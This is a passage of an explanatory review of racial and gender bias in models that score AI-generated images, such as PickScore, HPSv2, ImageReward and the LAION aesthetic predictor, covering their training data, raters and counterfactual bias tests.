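# Demographic and cultural bias in the models that score generated images

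## What image scorers are and where they are used

An image scorer is a learned model that gives a picture a single number for how good it looks or how much people will like it. Researchers and companies that build text-to-image generators, programs that turn a written prompt into a picture, use scorers where asking people would take too long or cost too much. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" specifies no race, gender or age, so a generator can produce pictures of many different people in white coats. A scorer ranks these pictures by decimal scores, which are almost never exactly tied, so when two photos are equally sharp and well lit, some other difference, possibly the doctor's face, determines which ranks higher.

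In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested scorers with prompts such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital". They assume that a scorer should measure image quality and stay neutral about the demographics of the people pictured when the prompt doesn't specify them. How well a scorer can do this depends partly on how it computes its score.

### Diffusion models and CLIP

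Most current generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to real pictures and the model learns to predict the noise so that a program can subtract it. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the prompt steering each step. The same prompt gives a different picture when the starting noise changes, so repeated requests for a doctor often produce pictures of different people. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) followed one generator through 40 steps, estimating the finished picture at each step and scoring the estimate. Every estimate scored low up to about step 15, and after about step 30 the scores separated good pictures from bad ones.

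CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder outputs a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, in the same shared space. Training on captioned images pulls each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The angle between an image's vector and a text's vector can then be used to measure how well the two match. For example, a photo of a doctor forms a smaller angle with "a photo of a doctor" than with "a photo of a bridge". Captions often mention who is in a picture, so a CLIP vector can carry information about a person's apparent gender or race as well as details such as a white coat. Nearly every scorer described below is built on CLIP or a closely related model.

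### How each scorer arrives at its number

The simplest of these scorers is the aesthetic predictor from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) says the predictor estimates how people would rate an image when asked how much they like it on a scale from 1 to 10. Its only input is the image's CLIP vector, so a picture gets the same rating whether the user's prompt asked for a doctor or a dentist. Schuhmann's team also tried more complex networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better, but kept a linear model because its top-ranked images looked best to them.

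The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) describes the same predictor as a network of five layers. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* shows that the network omits the usual non-linear functions between layers, so the five layers are equivalent to a single weighted sum. The predicted rating is a constant plus the sum of each CLIP coordinate times a fixed weight. The gap between the average scores of two sets of images is therefore the weighted sum of the differences between their average CLIP vectors. For photos of male and female doctors, that gap is zero only if the weighted differences happen to cancel, which the training does not require.

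The other scorers are preference models. They take both the prompt and the image as input, and they are trained on people's choices between generated images rather than on ratings of single images.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes PickScore, a large version of CLIP trained further on recorded human choices. Its score is the inner product of the prompt's vector and the image's vector, times a learned scaling factor. HPSv2 is also a CLIP model trained further on human choices, but its score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100. HPSv2.1 followed in 2024, trained on datasets described in the code repository *HPS v2* (tgxs002) as higher quality.

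ImageReward uses BLIP, another model that links images and text. It uses cross-attention to relate each part of the text to each part of the image, and a small network then reduces the result to one number. Xu and colleagues found that the model overfitted quickly, so they froze some of BLIP's layers.

*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MPS, which gives an image separate scores for aesthetics, detail, fit with the prompt and overall quality. Each of these conditions has its own list of words, which for aesthetics includes "light", "color" and "clarity". The model compares the list with the prompt and masks out the prompt words that have little to do with the condition, so that cross-attention links the image only to the remaining words.

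*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a much larger model that processes images and text together. It also changes the output to a mean and a spread, which define a bell curve for the score. The spread is meant to account for image pairs on which human raters are inconsistent.

### Learning from choices

For all their differences in build, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3 learn from choices by much the same rule. If image A has score a and image B has score b, the model's probability that a person picks A is the logistic function of the difference:

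P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. Kirstain and colleagues use a softmax over two images, which is equivalent, and count a tie as half a choice for each image. In HPSv3 the formula averages over both bell curves, which moves the probability towards 50% when the spreads are wide.

Suppose two pictures of doctors have scores of 20.5 and 20.0. The difference is 0.5, so the model gives a 62% chance that the rater chose the first picture. The loss is 0.47 if the rater chose the first picture and 0.97 if the rater chose the second. In the second case, the training step changes the network to narrow or reverse the difference.

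Over many pairs, the difference between two images' scores settles where the predicted probability matches how often raters chose each image. Suppose raters chose a picture of a male doctor over an otherwise equal picture of a female doctor 55% of the time. The loss is then lowest when male doctors score higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A real network only approximates this, since it has to fit hundreds of thousands of pairs at once. But the loss is the same whether raters were responding to sharper focus or to the doctor's gender, so a slight preference for male doctors produces consistently higher scores for them.

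The human choices that preference models learn from are noisy. ImageReward's annotators agreed with one another on about 65% of pairs, and the trained scorer matched the recorded choices at about the same rate. PickScore's accuracy on its own test set was 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for people who had not written the prompts and 56.8% for random guessing. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, though the people in the comparison did not know what the original user had in mind. A preference model's predictions are closer to average taste than to any one person's.

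Different models score images on different scales. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, report that one generated portrait received 0.79 from ImageReward, 20.52 from PickScore, 0.30 from HPSv2.1 and 9.23 from MPS. The pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would leave it unchanged. According to the HPSv2 repository, scores should be compared only between images made from the same prompt, and never across versions 2.0 and 2.1. A score gap of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much a scorer's scores usually vary. To account for this, Abdel Magid and colleagues rescale each scorer's output to a mean of zero and a variance of one within each dataset.

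### Five uses

The earliest use of image scorers in building a generator is to filter its training data. LAION sorted 2.37 billion images with English captions by predicted rating. About 600 million scored 5 or more, and the developers of the first Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, trained it on that subset. Only 625,000 scored 6.5 or more, roughly one in a thousand of the images in that subset. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) note that computer vision researchers commonly treat 6.5 as the mark of a high-quality image. Developers also use scorers to filter training data for other scorers. For part of HPSv3's training data, Ma and colleagues kept only the real photographs with the top 10% of aesthetic scores in each category.

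Developers also use scorers to evaluate whole models, by averaging the scores of many outputs over a fixed list of prompts. A good reason to adopt them was that the older standard, FID, compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs and does not use the prompt. When Kirstain and colleagues had people compare nine models, the PickScore results correlated with the human verdicts at 0.917, while the FID results were nearly the reverse of those verdicts, with a correlation of −0.900.

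A third use is best-of-n selection, which means generating n images for one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues showed examples of ImageReward selecting one image out of 64. In the PickScore experiments, human raters preferred the image PickScore selected to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time, and to the image an aesthetic predictor selected 85.1% of the time. Best-of-n selection can only choose among images the generator has already made, so if all n images of a doctor show men, the selected image will also show a man.

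Noise optimisation and fine-tuning go further by changing what the generator produces. Noise optimisation keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts the starting noise of a single image, step by step, to raise its score. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it affects every image the model makes afterwards, including those made for users who don't know about the scorer.

### Which scorers are still in use

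Several of these models date from 2022 and 2023, when generators were far weaker, but researchers still rely on them. In October 2026, Mannering and colleagues described PickScore, ImageReward, MPS and the HPS series as routine tools for guiding generation, fine-tuning, dataset filtering and evaluation. Researchers also still use the preference data. *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) takes prompts from the datasets behind HPSv2 and PickScore, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits individual taste models to the choices of 631 people who used the Pick-a-Pic website.

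Older scorers do have problems. Ma and colleagues object that the earlier preference models learned mostly from images by Stable Diffusion and its variants, and that nobody had checked how well they work on images from newer generators. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), Ba, Zhang and colleagues argue that scorers based on CLIP and BLIP give lower scores to richly detailed pictures because the prompt doesn't mention the extra detail. Their figures suggest that the problem varies between scorers. Given a detailed picture and an ordinary one that users had liked, ImageReward ranked the detailed picture higher in 58% of cases and PickScore in 75%. The test assumes that the detailed picture is better.

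Much less is known about commercial products. Taylor and colleagues note that developers have grown wary of disclosing training data. The 2024 model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only synthetic data and filtered public data, without naming a filter. Mannering and colleagues say that most open-weight models on the image leaderboard of LMArena, a site where visitors vote between images from two models, have had some training towards human preferences. This does not show which scorer, if any, each developer used.

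### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that a scorer is biased may mean any of three things, and a finding about one does not establish the others.

They may mean that the scorer has a score gap, which means it gives higher scores, on average, to pictures of one group or in one style. To test for this, a researcher only needs counterfactual image sets, which are matched pictures meant to differ only in, say, a pictured doctor's perceived race. The researcher scores all the pictures and compares the averages. The result is reliable only if the pictures are well matched. If the edit that changes the face also changes the lighting, some of the gap may be due to the lighting.

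Calling a scorer biased may mean that using it changes who or what appears in the pictures. A gap in average scores between groups makes this plausible but doesn't guarantee it. A lenient filter may let through almost all the images of both groups, and a gap that is small compared with the ordinary variation between pictures will seldom decide which of four images is chosen. Depictions can also shift without an average gap, because noise optimisation alters the whole picture and may change a face while improving something else. Showing that the scorer changes depictions requires comparing outputs with and without it, using the same prompts and base model. It also requires a control for the effects of optimisation itself. Abdel Magid and colleagues included one by optimising images for fine-grained visual detail, which is computed by a formula that uses no training data.

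Or they may mean that the outputs become less varied. Suppose a generator's hundred doctors are 70 women and 30 men. If optimisation changes them to 30 women and 70 men, the depiction has shifted but the gender mix is as varied as before. If it keeps the 70 women and 30 men but gives all hundred the same pose, smile and soft window light, the pictures have become more alike even though the gender balance is unchanged. Measuring this requires generating many images for each prompt and deciding which kind of variety to count, whether of people, composition or style.

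## The images and people the scorers learned from

A scorer can acquire a preference for one group at several stages. The generators that supplied the training images may have drawn one group more convincingly than another. Raters may have their own preference, and instructions can encourage it by asking which picture they like rather than which one fits the prompt. A scorer built on CLIP also starts with whatever associations CLIP formed from captioned images.

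### The ratings behind the LAION aesthetic predictor

Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher and LAION's founder, built the aesthetic predictor alone. Taylor and colleagues reconstructed his process from a blog post, code and data repositories, an academic paper and a ten-minute video. The video does not appear in search results, and they found it only by searching LAION's chat server. Schuhmann trained the predictor on 428,632 images from three collections.

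About 60% of the images are photographs from AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis). Computer vision researchers scraped them in 2012 from dpchallenge.com, an English-language photography contest site that opened in 2002. Visitors to the site had rated each picture about 210 times on average. Another 34% come from SAC (Simulacra Aesthetic Captions). AI enthusiasts generated these pictures with a chat bot in 2022 and voted on them. The 50 most active of SAC's 294 raters gave 87.4% of the ratings. The remaining 6% are web images from LAION-Logos, which 18 LAION volunteers rated to help the predictor judge pictures containing text.

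The typical image in SAC and LAION-Logos has a single rating. Schuhmann included each dataset once and trained on each image's average rating, so one vote in SAC had about as much influence as 175 votes in AVA. If the 50 most active SAC raters spread their votes evenly over the images, they and the 18 LAION volunteers determined more than a third of the ratings the predictor learned to reproduce.

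Very little is known about these people. According to SAC's documentation, nobody surveyed the participants. It assumes that most live in the United States and Europe, and says their taste will "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". LAION-Logos has one sentence of documentation. Taylor and colleagues infer that AVA's raters were mostly Western, based on the site's language and the fact that less than a third of the world's population was online at the time. That is a reasonable guess about geography, but it doesn't indicate the raters' gender or race.

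The ratings also measure different things. Contest voters judged a photograph against a theme, while SAC and LAION-Logos raters judged each picture by itself. In AVA, contests on unpleasant themes such as fear drew lower scores. The same portrait could therefore get a lower rating in a contest about fear than in one about happiness, although the predictor is not given the theme. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement. If half the voters give a photograph 9 and the other half give it 1, its average is 5, the same as a photograph that everyone rates 5. AVA's creators kept the full spread of votes partly for this reason, since the pictures that divided voters tended to be unconventional.

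Schuhmann chose the mix of datasets by comparing results by eye, relying on what he called his "subjective taste". He invited others to improve on the predictor, but by January 2026 LAION had not released a successor. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the large share of photographs in the training data may explain why the predictor rates realistic pictures highly. Confirming this would require retraining the predictor with one of the datasets left out. Schuhmann's data preparation would be hard to repeat exactly, because he can no longer find the code.

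### The people behind the preference data

PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward on ImageRewardDB, and HPSv2 on HPDv2, which Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Human Preference Score v2*. Mannering and colleagues quote the instructions for all three datasets, and the table lists them with what the dataset papers report about raters and images.

| | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | ImageRewardDB |
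|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 4,375 website users in the training set | 50 labellers and 7 quality checkers | Annotators from a data annotation company |
| Recruitment | Social media, including Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit | Contract work, after a trial ranking of 300 groups of images | Contract work, with training documents |
| Background reported | None | Gender, age, education, employment | Education: mostly college or above |
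| Instruction | "Click the image you personally prefer." | Rank by "personal aesthetic appeal", "text-image alignment" and "image quality" | Rank by "image-text alignment, high fidelity, and harmlessness" |
| Images for training | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL variants, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2, real photographs | DiffusionDB, a public collection of users' prompts and generated images |
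| Source | Kirstain and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |

Kirstain and colleagues wanted people who were making pictures for their own enjoyment, so they opened a website to the public. Users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the researchers replaced their identities with anonymous codes. Researchers can use the codes to group choices by user, as *Personalize at Test Time* did, but not by gender, race, age or country. The second version of the dataset, which has 851,293 pairs according to *FestDPO* (2026), comes from the same website. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that the data may contain users' biases.

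Users in the Pick-a-Pic training set made about 133 choices each on average. The site capped users at 1,000 choices and raised the cap from time to time, so some could have made far more. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the examples use a prompt that appears more than 50 times. PickScore's training gives less weight to examples with frequent prompts, which limits the influence of a popular prompt but not of a prolific user who writes many different ones.

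HPDv2's raters are better documented than Pick-a-Pic's, but there are far fewer of them. Of the 57 contractors, 32 were women and 25 were men, and 37 were between 25 and 35 years old. Wu and colleagues present these details as an advantage over anonymous internet data, but they don't list race or nationality or report whether men and women chose differently. The training set contains 107,515 groups of four images, each ranked by one person. If the 50 labellers shared the work equally, each supplied about 12,900 comparisons, nearly a hundred times as many as the average Pick-a-Pic user. One labeller's habit of choosing, say, younger faces would therefore influence HPSv2 far more than one user's habit would influence PickScore.

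The hiring process may have narrowed the range of taste further. In Wu and colleagues' trial, quality checkers compared each applicant's top choices with their own, and 61% of applicants were hired. There was no fixed standard, and applicants who often disagreed with the checkers could still be hired if they explained their choices well. Xu and colleagues had inspectors check every annotation for ImageRewardDB and send invalid ones back for relabelling. They then built the test set from annotators who agreed more closely with the researchers. ImageReward's accuracy of about 65% on that set therefore measures its agreement with people who already judged images much as its developers did.

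A Pick-a-Pic user who chooses an image of a doctor because the face is more attractive is following the instruction. An HPDv2 labeller has to weigh the face's appeal against image quality and fit with the prompt, but the quoted wording doesn't set the balance. The ImageRewardDB instruction leaves the least room for personal taste. Careful wording can limit the influence of taste but doesn't remove it. In an experiment by Mannering and colleagues, raters favoured attractive faces even when asked about fidelity, though less strongly than when asked for their aesthetic preference.

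### The images on offer

Raters can choose only among the images they are shown. On the Pick-a-Pic website, a user saw two images and clicked on one, and the site replaced the rejected image with a new one. A single appealing portrait could therefore win several comparisons in a row, each of which became a training example.

In HPDv2, the two images in a pair come from different sources, so a difference between generators can look like a preference about people. Suppose generator A draws 80% of its doctors as men and generator B draws 50% as men. Suppose also that raters choose A's picture 70% of the time because it is sharper, regardless of who is in it. Among pairs that show one man and one woman, the man's picture would win 62% of the time. A preference model trained on these choices could learn to score men higher, although no rater cared about gender.

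Wu and colleagues tried to remove bias from HPDv2, but only the bias that came from a narrow range of generators and repetitive style words. In DiffusionDB, the source of most of their prompts, 28.5% of prompts mention the art site ArtStation and 15% name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski. The team had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences, which made such names less common but can also change who should appear in the picture. For example, one prompt asked for a Star Wars portrait of the actor Robert Redford as the character Jacen Solo, and the rewritten version mentions only the character.

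### What the recorded choices show

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (*From Preferences to Prejudice*, 2025) looked for group preferences in the choices themselves. They started from 42 verbs, such as "bake" and "read", that earlier research had linked to gender or ethnic stereotypes. A language model extracted the verb and any mention of gender or ethnicity from each caption, and three visual question-answering models labelled the people in the images. This left 28,783 choices from HPDv2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic.

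When raters chose between an image of a man and an image of a woman, those in HPDv2 favoured men for 18 of the 26 verbs that had usable pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, 18 verbs had usable pairs, and raters favoured women for 11 of them.

Neither count is strong evidence by itself. If men and women were equally likely to come out ahead for each verb, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. Counting verbs also weights a verb with a handful of pairs the same as one with thousands.

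Some of the choices may simply reflect the prompt. More than a quarter of the HPDv2 training prompts are captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. These captions often describe who is pictured, as in "A woman wearing a net on her head cutting a cake." A rater who rejects a picture of a man for this caption is checking accuracy. Cai and colleagues don't describe removing such pairs or adjusting for which generator made each image.

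They also report that White people make up 43.34% of preferred depictions in HPDv2 and 40.08% in Pick-a-Pic, and they call this a strong preference for White people. The figures show a preference only if White people made up a smaller share of the people in the images on offer. If half the people pictured in a dataset were White, for example, a figure of 43% would mean that raters chose them slightly less often than they would by chance. The table behind the claim, captioned as an ethnicity distribution, gives one percentage for each group in each dataset and does not include each group's share of the images on offer.

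That share could well have been high. When Cai and colleagues prompted ModelScope, a video generator without preference training, for a "person" without specifying ethnicity, about 91% of the videos showed a White person. The image generators behind the two datasets may have been less skewed, but they probably didn't draw all groups equally often. A sounder test would use the same method as for gender, taking only pairs in which one image shows a White person and the other does not.

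Another experiment in the same paper is also evidence against a learned preference for White people. Cai and colleagues generated images from prompts that differed only in the stated ethnicity, scored them, and converted the scores into percentage shares for seven groups, so equal scores would give each group 14.3%. The White group's share was about 16% with plain CLIP, about 15% with PickScore and about 10% with HPSv2.

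Some ethnic groups rarely appear. Southeast Asian people account for 1.39% of the depictions in HPDv2 and 0.20% in Pick-a-Pic. If the Pick-a-Pic figure applies to all 14,958 choices analysed, that is about 30 choices. A scorer with so few examples has to rely mostly on what it learned from pictures of other people, or on what CLIP had already learned.

### What CLIP had already learned

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examines a collection of about 400 million captioned web images that the OpenCLIP project used to train several open versions of CLIP. The researchers used a detector to find people in the images and classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million of those people. About 42% were labeled as men and 35% as women. About 28% were labeled White, roughly four times the share labeled Black, the next largest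 group. Race was marked as unclear for more than half of the people, so White people are the majority of those with a race label. These labels are uncertain, but in a check on 648 images, the race classifier's labels agreed with human annotators' labels almost as well as the annotators' labels agreed with one another.

The captions also differ between groups. Among images whose captions contain a crime-related word, the share of men is 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole. The share of Black people is 51% higher and the share of Middle Eastern people 206% higher, while the share of White people is 22% lower. Captions are negative in tone for 33% of images of men and 21% of images of women. Training on these pairings could lead CLIP to match words about crime more closely with a photo of a Middle Eastern man than with a similar photo of a White man.

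Girrbach and colleagues tested this link for gender, using more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they took images that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured whether CLIP placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. In a linear fit, the first measure explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the second, depending on which pictures they used to test CLIP. They did not retrain CLIP on altered captions, so the result is a correlation, although the captions are the most obvious place for CLIP to have learned to associate sailors with men. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White.

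Most scorers use different backbones from those in this analysis. The LAION predictor uses a CLIP model from OpenAI, which has not released the training images. PickScore started from CLIP-H, a larger OpenCLIP model, and ImageReward uses BLIP. Girrbach and colleagues found similar correlations across 12 CLIP models, so the other versions of CLIP probably have similar associations.

How much of what CLIP learned remains in a finished scorer depends on the later training. The LAION predictor leaves CLIP unchanged. PickScore's training adjusted CLIP, but it took less than an hour on eight processors and covered about 512,000 examples, slightly less than one pass through the data.

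Brief training can still change a scorer a great deal. Cai and colleagues compared scores for generated images of men and women before and after training on preference data. Plain CLIP scored women slightly higher on average, while HPSv2, which was trained on HPDv2, scored men much higher. So large a gap is very unlikely to have come from CLIP, which supports the verb counts for HPDv2, but the cause could be either the raters' taste or differences between the generators. PickScore's average gap was statistically indistinguishable from CLIP's, so its slight lean towards women may come from CLIP. HPSv2.1 also leans slightly towards women. Its developers have not released its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the change from HPSv2 came from new images, new raters or new instructions.

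## How perceived race and gender change a score

Only a test on images can show whether a scorer favours one group, though its training data can suggest why it might. Researchers run this test by scoring every version of a picture in a counterfactual image set against the same prompt.

A prompt used to test for bias has to leave out the attribute under test, because most scorers measure both a picture's quality and how well it fits the text. For "a photo of a female doctor", a lower score for a picture of a man is correct. For "a photo of a doctor", otherwise similar pictures of a man and a woman both fit, so a scorer that measured only quality and fit should give them about the same score.

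### Three collections of matched images

Abdel Magid and colleagues used CLIP, PickScore, ImageReward, HPS and VQAScore to score images from three existing collections. CausalFace contains synthetic faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. SocialCounterfactuals shows people in different occupations, with cues such as uniforms and workplaces, and PAIRS covers various professions and everyday surroundings. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes.

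Some of the prompts named an occupation, as in "a photo of a nurse". Others described a person with an adjective such as "honest", "poor" or "liberal", taken from two psychological models of stereotypes. Another set came from an earlier benchmark for image generators and included loaded words such as "thug" and "exotic".

For each combination of scorer, collection and prompt, they fitted a linear regression:

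score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

β₁ measures differences between racial groups, and β₂ measures the difference between women and men. The interaction, β₃, measures any difference that remains after adding those two effects. Suppose White men average 0.3, White women 0.1 and Black men 0.0. If the two effects added up, Black women would average −0.2. If they actually average −0.6, the interaction is −0.4, a penalty that separate averages for race and gender would not show. Because the researchers rescaled the scores to a variance of one, a coefficient of 0.5 means a gap of half a standard deviation.

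### Gender gaps and occupations

Averaged over the scorers, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation, as did 23.4 of the 30 with the largest interactions between race and gender. The occupations with large gender gaps included nurse and receptionist, which people tend to associate with women, and handyman, which they tend to associate with men.

The figure of 27.4 may partly reflect the mix of prompts. The two psychological models supply only about 40 different adjectives, so a long list of occupations could fill most of the top 30 even if the scorers were no more sensitive to gender for jobs than for adjectives. A comparison with employment figures is better evidence. Abdel Magid and colleagues plotted each occupation's gender gap in scores against the share of its workers who are women, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The scorers tended to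 give higher scores to the gender that makes up most of an occupation's workers. But they also gave men higher scores in a substantial number of occupations where most workers are women, with no matching pattern in favour of women.

These results are compatible. Suppose a scorer's score for women minus its score for men is 0.01 × (the percentage of women in the job − 65). Women then score 0.25 higher in a job where 90% are women, and men score 0.55 higher in a job where 10% are. In a job where 55% are women, men still score 0.10 higher. The gap follows employment, but it changes sign at 65% women instead of 50%, which favours men.

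The scorers didn't need employment data to link jobs with genders. Girrbach and colleagues found that CLIP tends to place a word closer to pictures of the gender that appears with it in captioned images, and web images partly reflect who does which job. Resemblance to the real workforce doesn't justify the difference in scores, because a picture of a male nurse fits a prompt for a nurse as well as a picture of a female nurse does. It also can't explain higher scores for men in jobs that mostly women do.

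The effect of occupation was strongest in CausalFace and weaker in SocialCounterfactuals. Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that uniforms and workplaces partly suppress the influence of the face. This makes sense, since a stethoscope or a hospital ward is evidence that someone is a doctor, and a plain portrait has no such evidence. The rescaling may also contribute, because pictures with varied backgrounds and clothes probably have more varied scores, which makes the same raw gap a smaller fraction of a standard deviation.

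In SocialCounterfactuals, some of the largest gender gaps came from words that suggest weakness, threat or sex, such as "meek", "poor", "terrorist" and "seductive". Racial gaps were also large for such words and for words about belief, such as "liberal" and "religious". The researchers acknowledge that some of their prompts may be unlike those the scorers learned from. These gaps are therefore weaker evidence about everyday requests than the gaps for nurses and doctors.

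### Which groups rank highest

For race, Abdel Magid and colleagues also ranked the pictures within each matched set by score, with 1 as the highest, and averaged the ranks for each racial group across genders and sets. This compares each picture only with its own matches, whereas the regression has no term for the set a picture belongs to. However, ranks don't show how far apart the scores are, so scores of 20.51, 20.50 and 20.49 give the same ranks as 22, 20 and 18.

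HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, with White men above White women. The order held even for negative prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", where a high score means that the picture fits the description well. A scorer that only linked White faces with good qualities would rank them high for "honest" and low for "dishonest". HPS and ImageReward ranked them high for both, which suggests a general preference for pictures of White people.

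VQAScore ranked White subjects above Black subjects for positive prompts and reversed that order for negative ones, in all three collections. This reversal looks like a learned stereotype, and it would matter most for prompts that contain a judgement about the person. CLIP generally ranked Black subjects last. The differences between groups were smaller for CLIP, PickScore and VQAScore than for HPS and ImageReward.

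### How far to trust the matching

Abdel Magid and colleagues note that the people in matched pictures may differ in earrings or facial hair as well as race or gender, and that backgrounds can change slightly. Averaging over many sets removes the effect of these differences only if they are random. If the women in a collection wear earrings more often than the men, the measured gender gap includes the effect of earrings on the score.

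Better editing could reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because nobody can specify exactly how a photo would look if only the person's race were different. Race is a social category that people perceive from many features together. For a developer who ranks generated pictures, the score gap affects the ranking whether it comes from the face or from details such as earrings, but the source matters when the developer tries to correct the gap.

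Another concern is that the researchers treat a coefficient as significant when p is below 0.05 and mention no correction for testing many prompts. Five scorers, three collections and, say, 100 prompts would require 1,500 regressions. If no scorer had a gender gap, chance would still produce about 75 significant gender coefficients. But chance would not make the gaps follow employment figures.

The consistency of the racial rankings is harder to judge. The model scores the same pictures for each prompt, so if the White subjects in one collection happened to be better lit, they could rank first for nearly every prompt. Agreement between collections is stronger evidence, because different teams built them.

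Statistical significance also doesn't measure the size of a gap. With enough pictures, a gap of a fiftieth of a standard deviation can be statistically significant, though it would rarely change which of two pictures scored higher. Abdel Magid and colleagues show the sizes of their effects only in charts, and they say the score differences between races vary even where the ranks are consistent.

### Sizes from a second benchmark

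To measure how much perceived race and gender change a score, Cai and colleagues used FLUX, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, to make pictures of people doing everyday things, with prompts such as "An East Asian woman is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen". One set of 294 prompts combined 42 verbs with seven ethnic groups and did not specify gender. A larger set of 1,176 prompts added one of four gender terms to each: man, woman, person or non-binary person. FLUX made 100 images for each prompt, or 117,600 for the larger set. Three annotators checked 100 images, and for 97 of them at least two annotators agreed that the picture showed the requested attributes.

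To test for gender, they scored the pictures against prompts that gave the person's ethnicity but not their gender. They standardised the scores, averaged them over each prompt's 100 images and subtracted the women's average from the men's. The table shows this difference in standard deviations, and a positive number means men scored higher. Although FLUX also made pictures of non-binary people, the measure compares only men and women.

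| People pictured | CLIP | HPSv2.0 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | −0.07 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| White | 0.03 | 0.61 | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| Black | −0.12 | 0.73 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Latino | −0.09 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.35 |
| East Asian | −0.13 | 0.48 | −0.30 | −0.23 |
| Southeast Asian | −0.09 | 0.52 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Indian | −0.05 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Middle Eastern | −0.06 | 0.65 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

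HPSv2.0 favours men in every group. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.60 means that a random picture of a man would outscore a random picture of a woman about 66% of the time. For the other three scorers, the average gaps are so small that a picture of the favoured gender would score higher at most about 53% of the time.

The averages are small, but the gaps within some groups are larger. PickScore has almost no gender gap for White people, but it favours women by 0.35 among Latino people and men by 0.15 among Indian people. A test that used only pictures of White people would have missed both of these gaps.

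For ethnicity, Cai and colleagues scored the pictures against prompts about "a person". The table gives the percentage shares, calculated from standardised scores. An equal share would be 14.3%.

| People pictured | CLIP | HPSv2.0 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 16.1% | 10.1% | 12.4% | 15.0% |
| Black | 14.3% | 13.6% | 11.1% | 17.1% |
| Latino | 14.2% | 16.7% | 18.1% | 13.1% |
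| East Asian | 15.7% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 17.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.2% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| Indian | 11.3% | 15.0% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 13.2% | 17.4% | 16.4% | 11.6% |

These percentages come from the softmax function, so the ratio of two shares depends on the difference between the underlying scores. They do not predict how often each group would appear in selected pictures. HPSv2.0 gives its highest group, Middle Eastern people, 17.4% and its lowest, White people, 10.1%. The logarithm of that ratio is about 0.55, so the gap between the two groups' scores is roughly half a standard deviation, nearly as large as the model's gender gap. The gap between the highest and lowest groups is about 0.5 for HPSv2.1 and PickScore and 0.35 for plain CLIP.

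No group ranks first or last with all four scorers. Indian people have the lowest share with CLIP and PickScore, White people with HPSv2.0, and Black people with HPSv2.1. Training on preference data changed which groups scored highest, but a measure of overall evenness stayed close to CLIP's level.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether each preference model differed from CLIP on 16 measures, using the 42 verbs as paired observations. HPSv2.0 differed significantly on 14 measures, HPSv2.1 on 10 and PickScore on 7. In total, 31 of 48 tests were significant. Chance would produce two or three, so running many tests doesn't explain most of the results. These tests measure change from CLIP rather than the gap itself, so a scorer could show no change and still have a gap that CLIP already had.

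The reported effect size for HPSv2.0's change in average gender gap is 1.59, which is very large by the usual standards. It is calculated by dividing the change by its spread across verbs, after averaging has removed most of the variation between individual images. It therefore indicates that the shift towards men was consistent across verbs such as baking and skating. The 0.60 in the table is a better guide to the size of the gap between individual pictures.

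The matching here is also looser than in an edited set. FLUX made each group's pictures from a separate prompt, so the kitchens or clothes may also differ between groups. Averaging 100 images doesn't remove a difference that FLUX produces consistently. But all four scorers rated the same pictures, so HPSv2.0's much larger gender gap must come from the scorer, even if HPSv2.0 is responding partly to clothes.

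### Conflicting results on race

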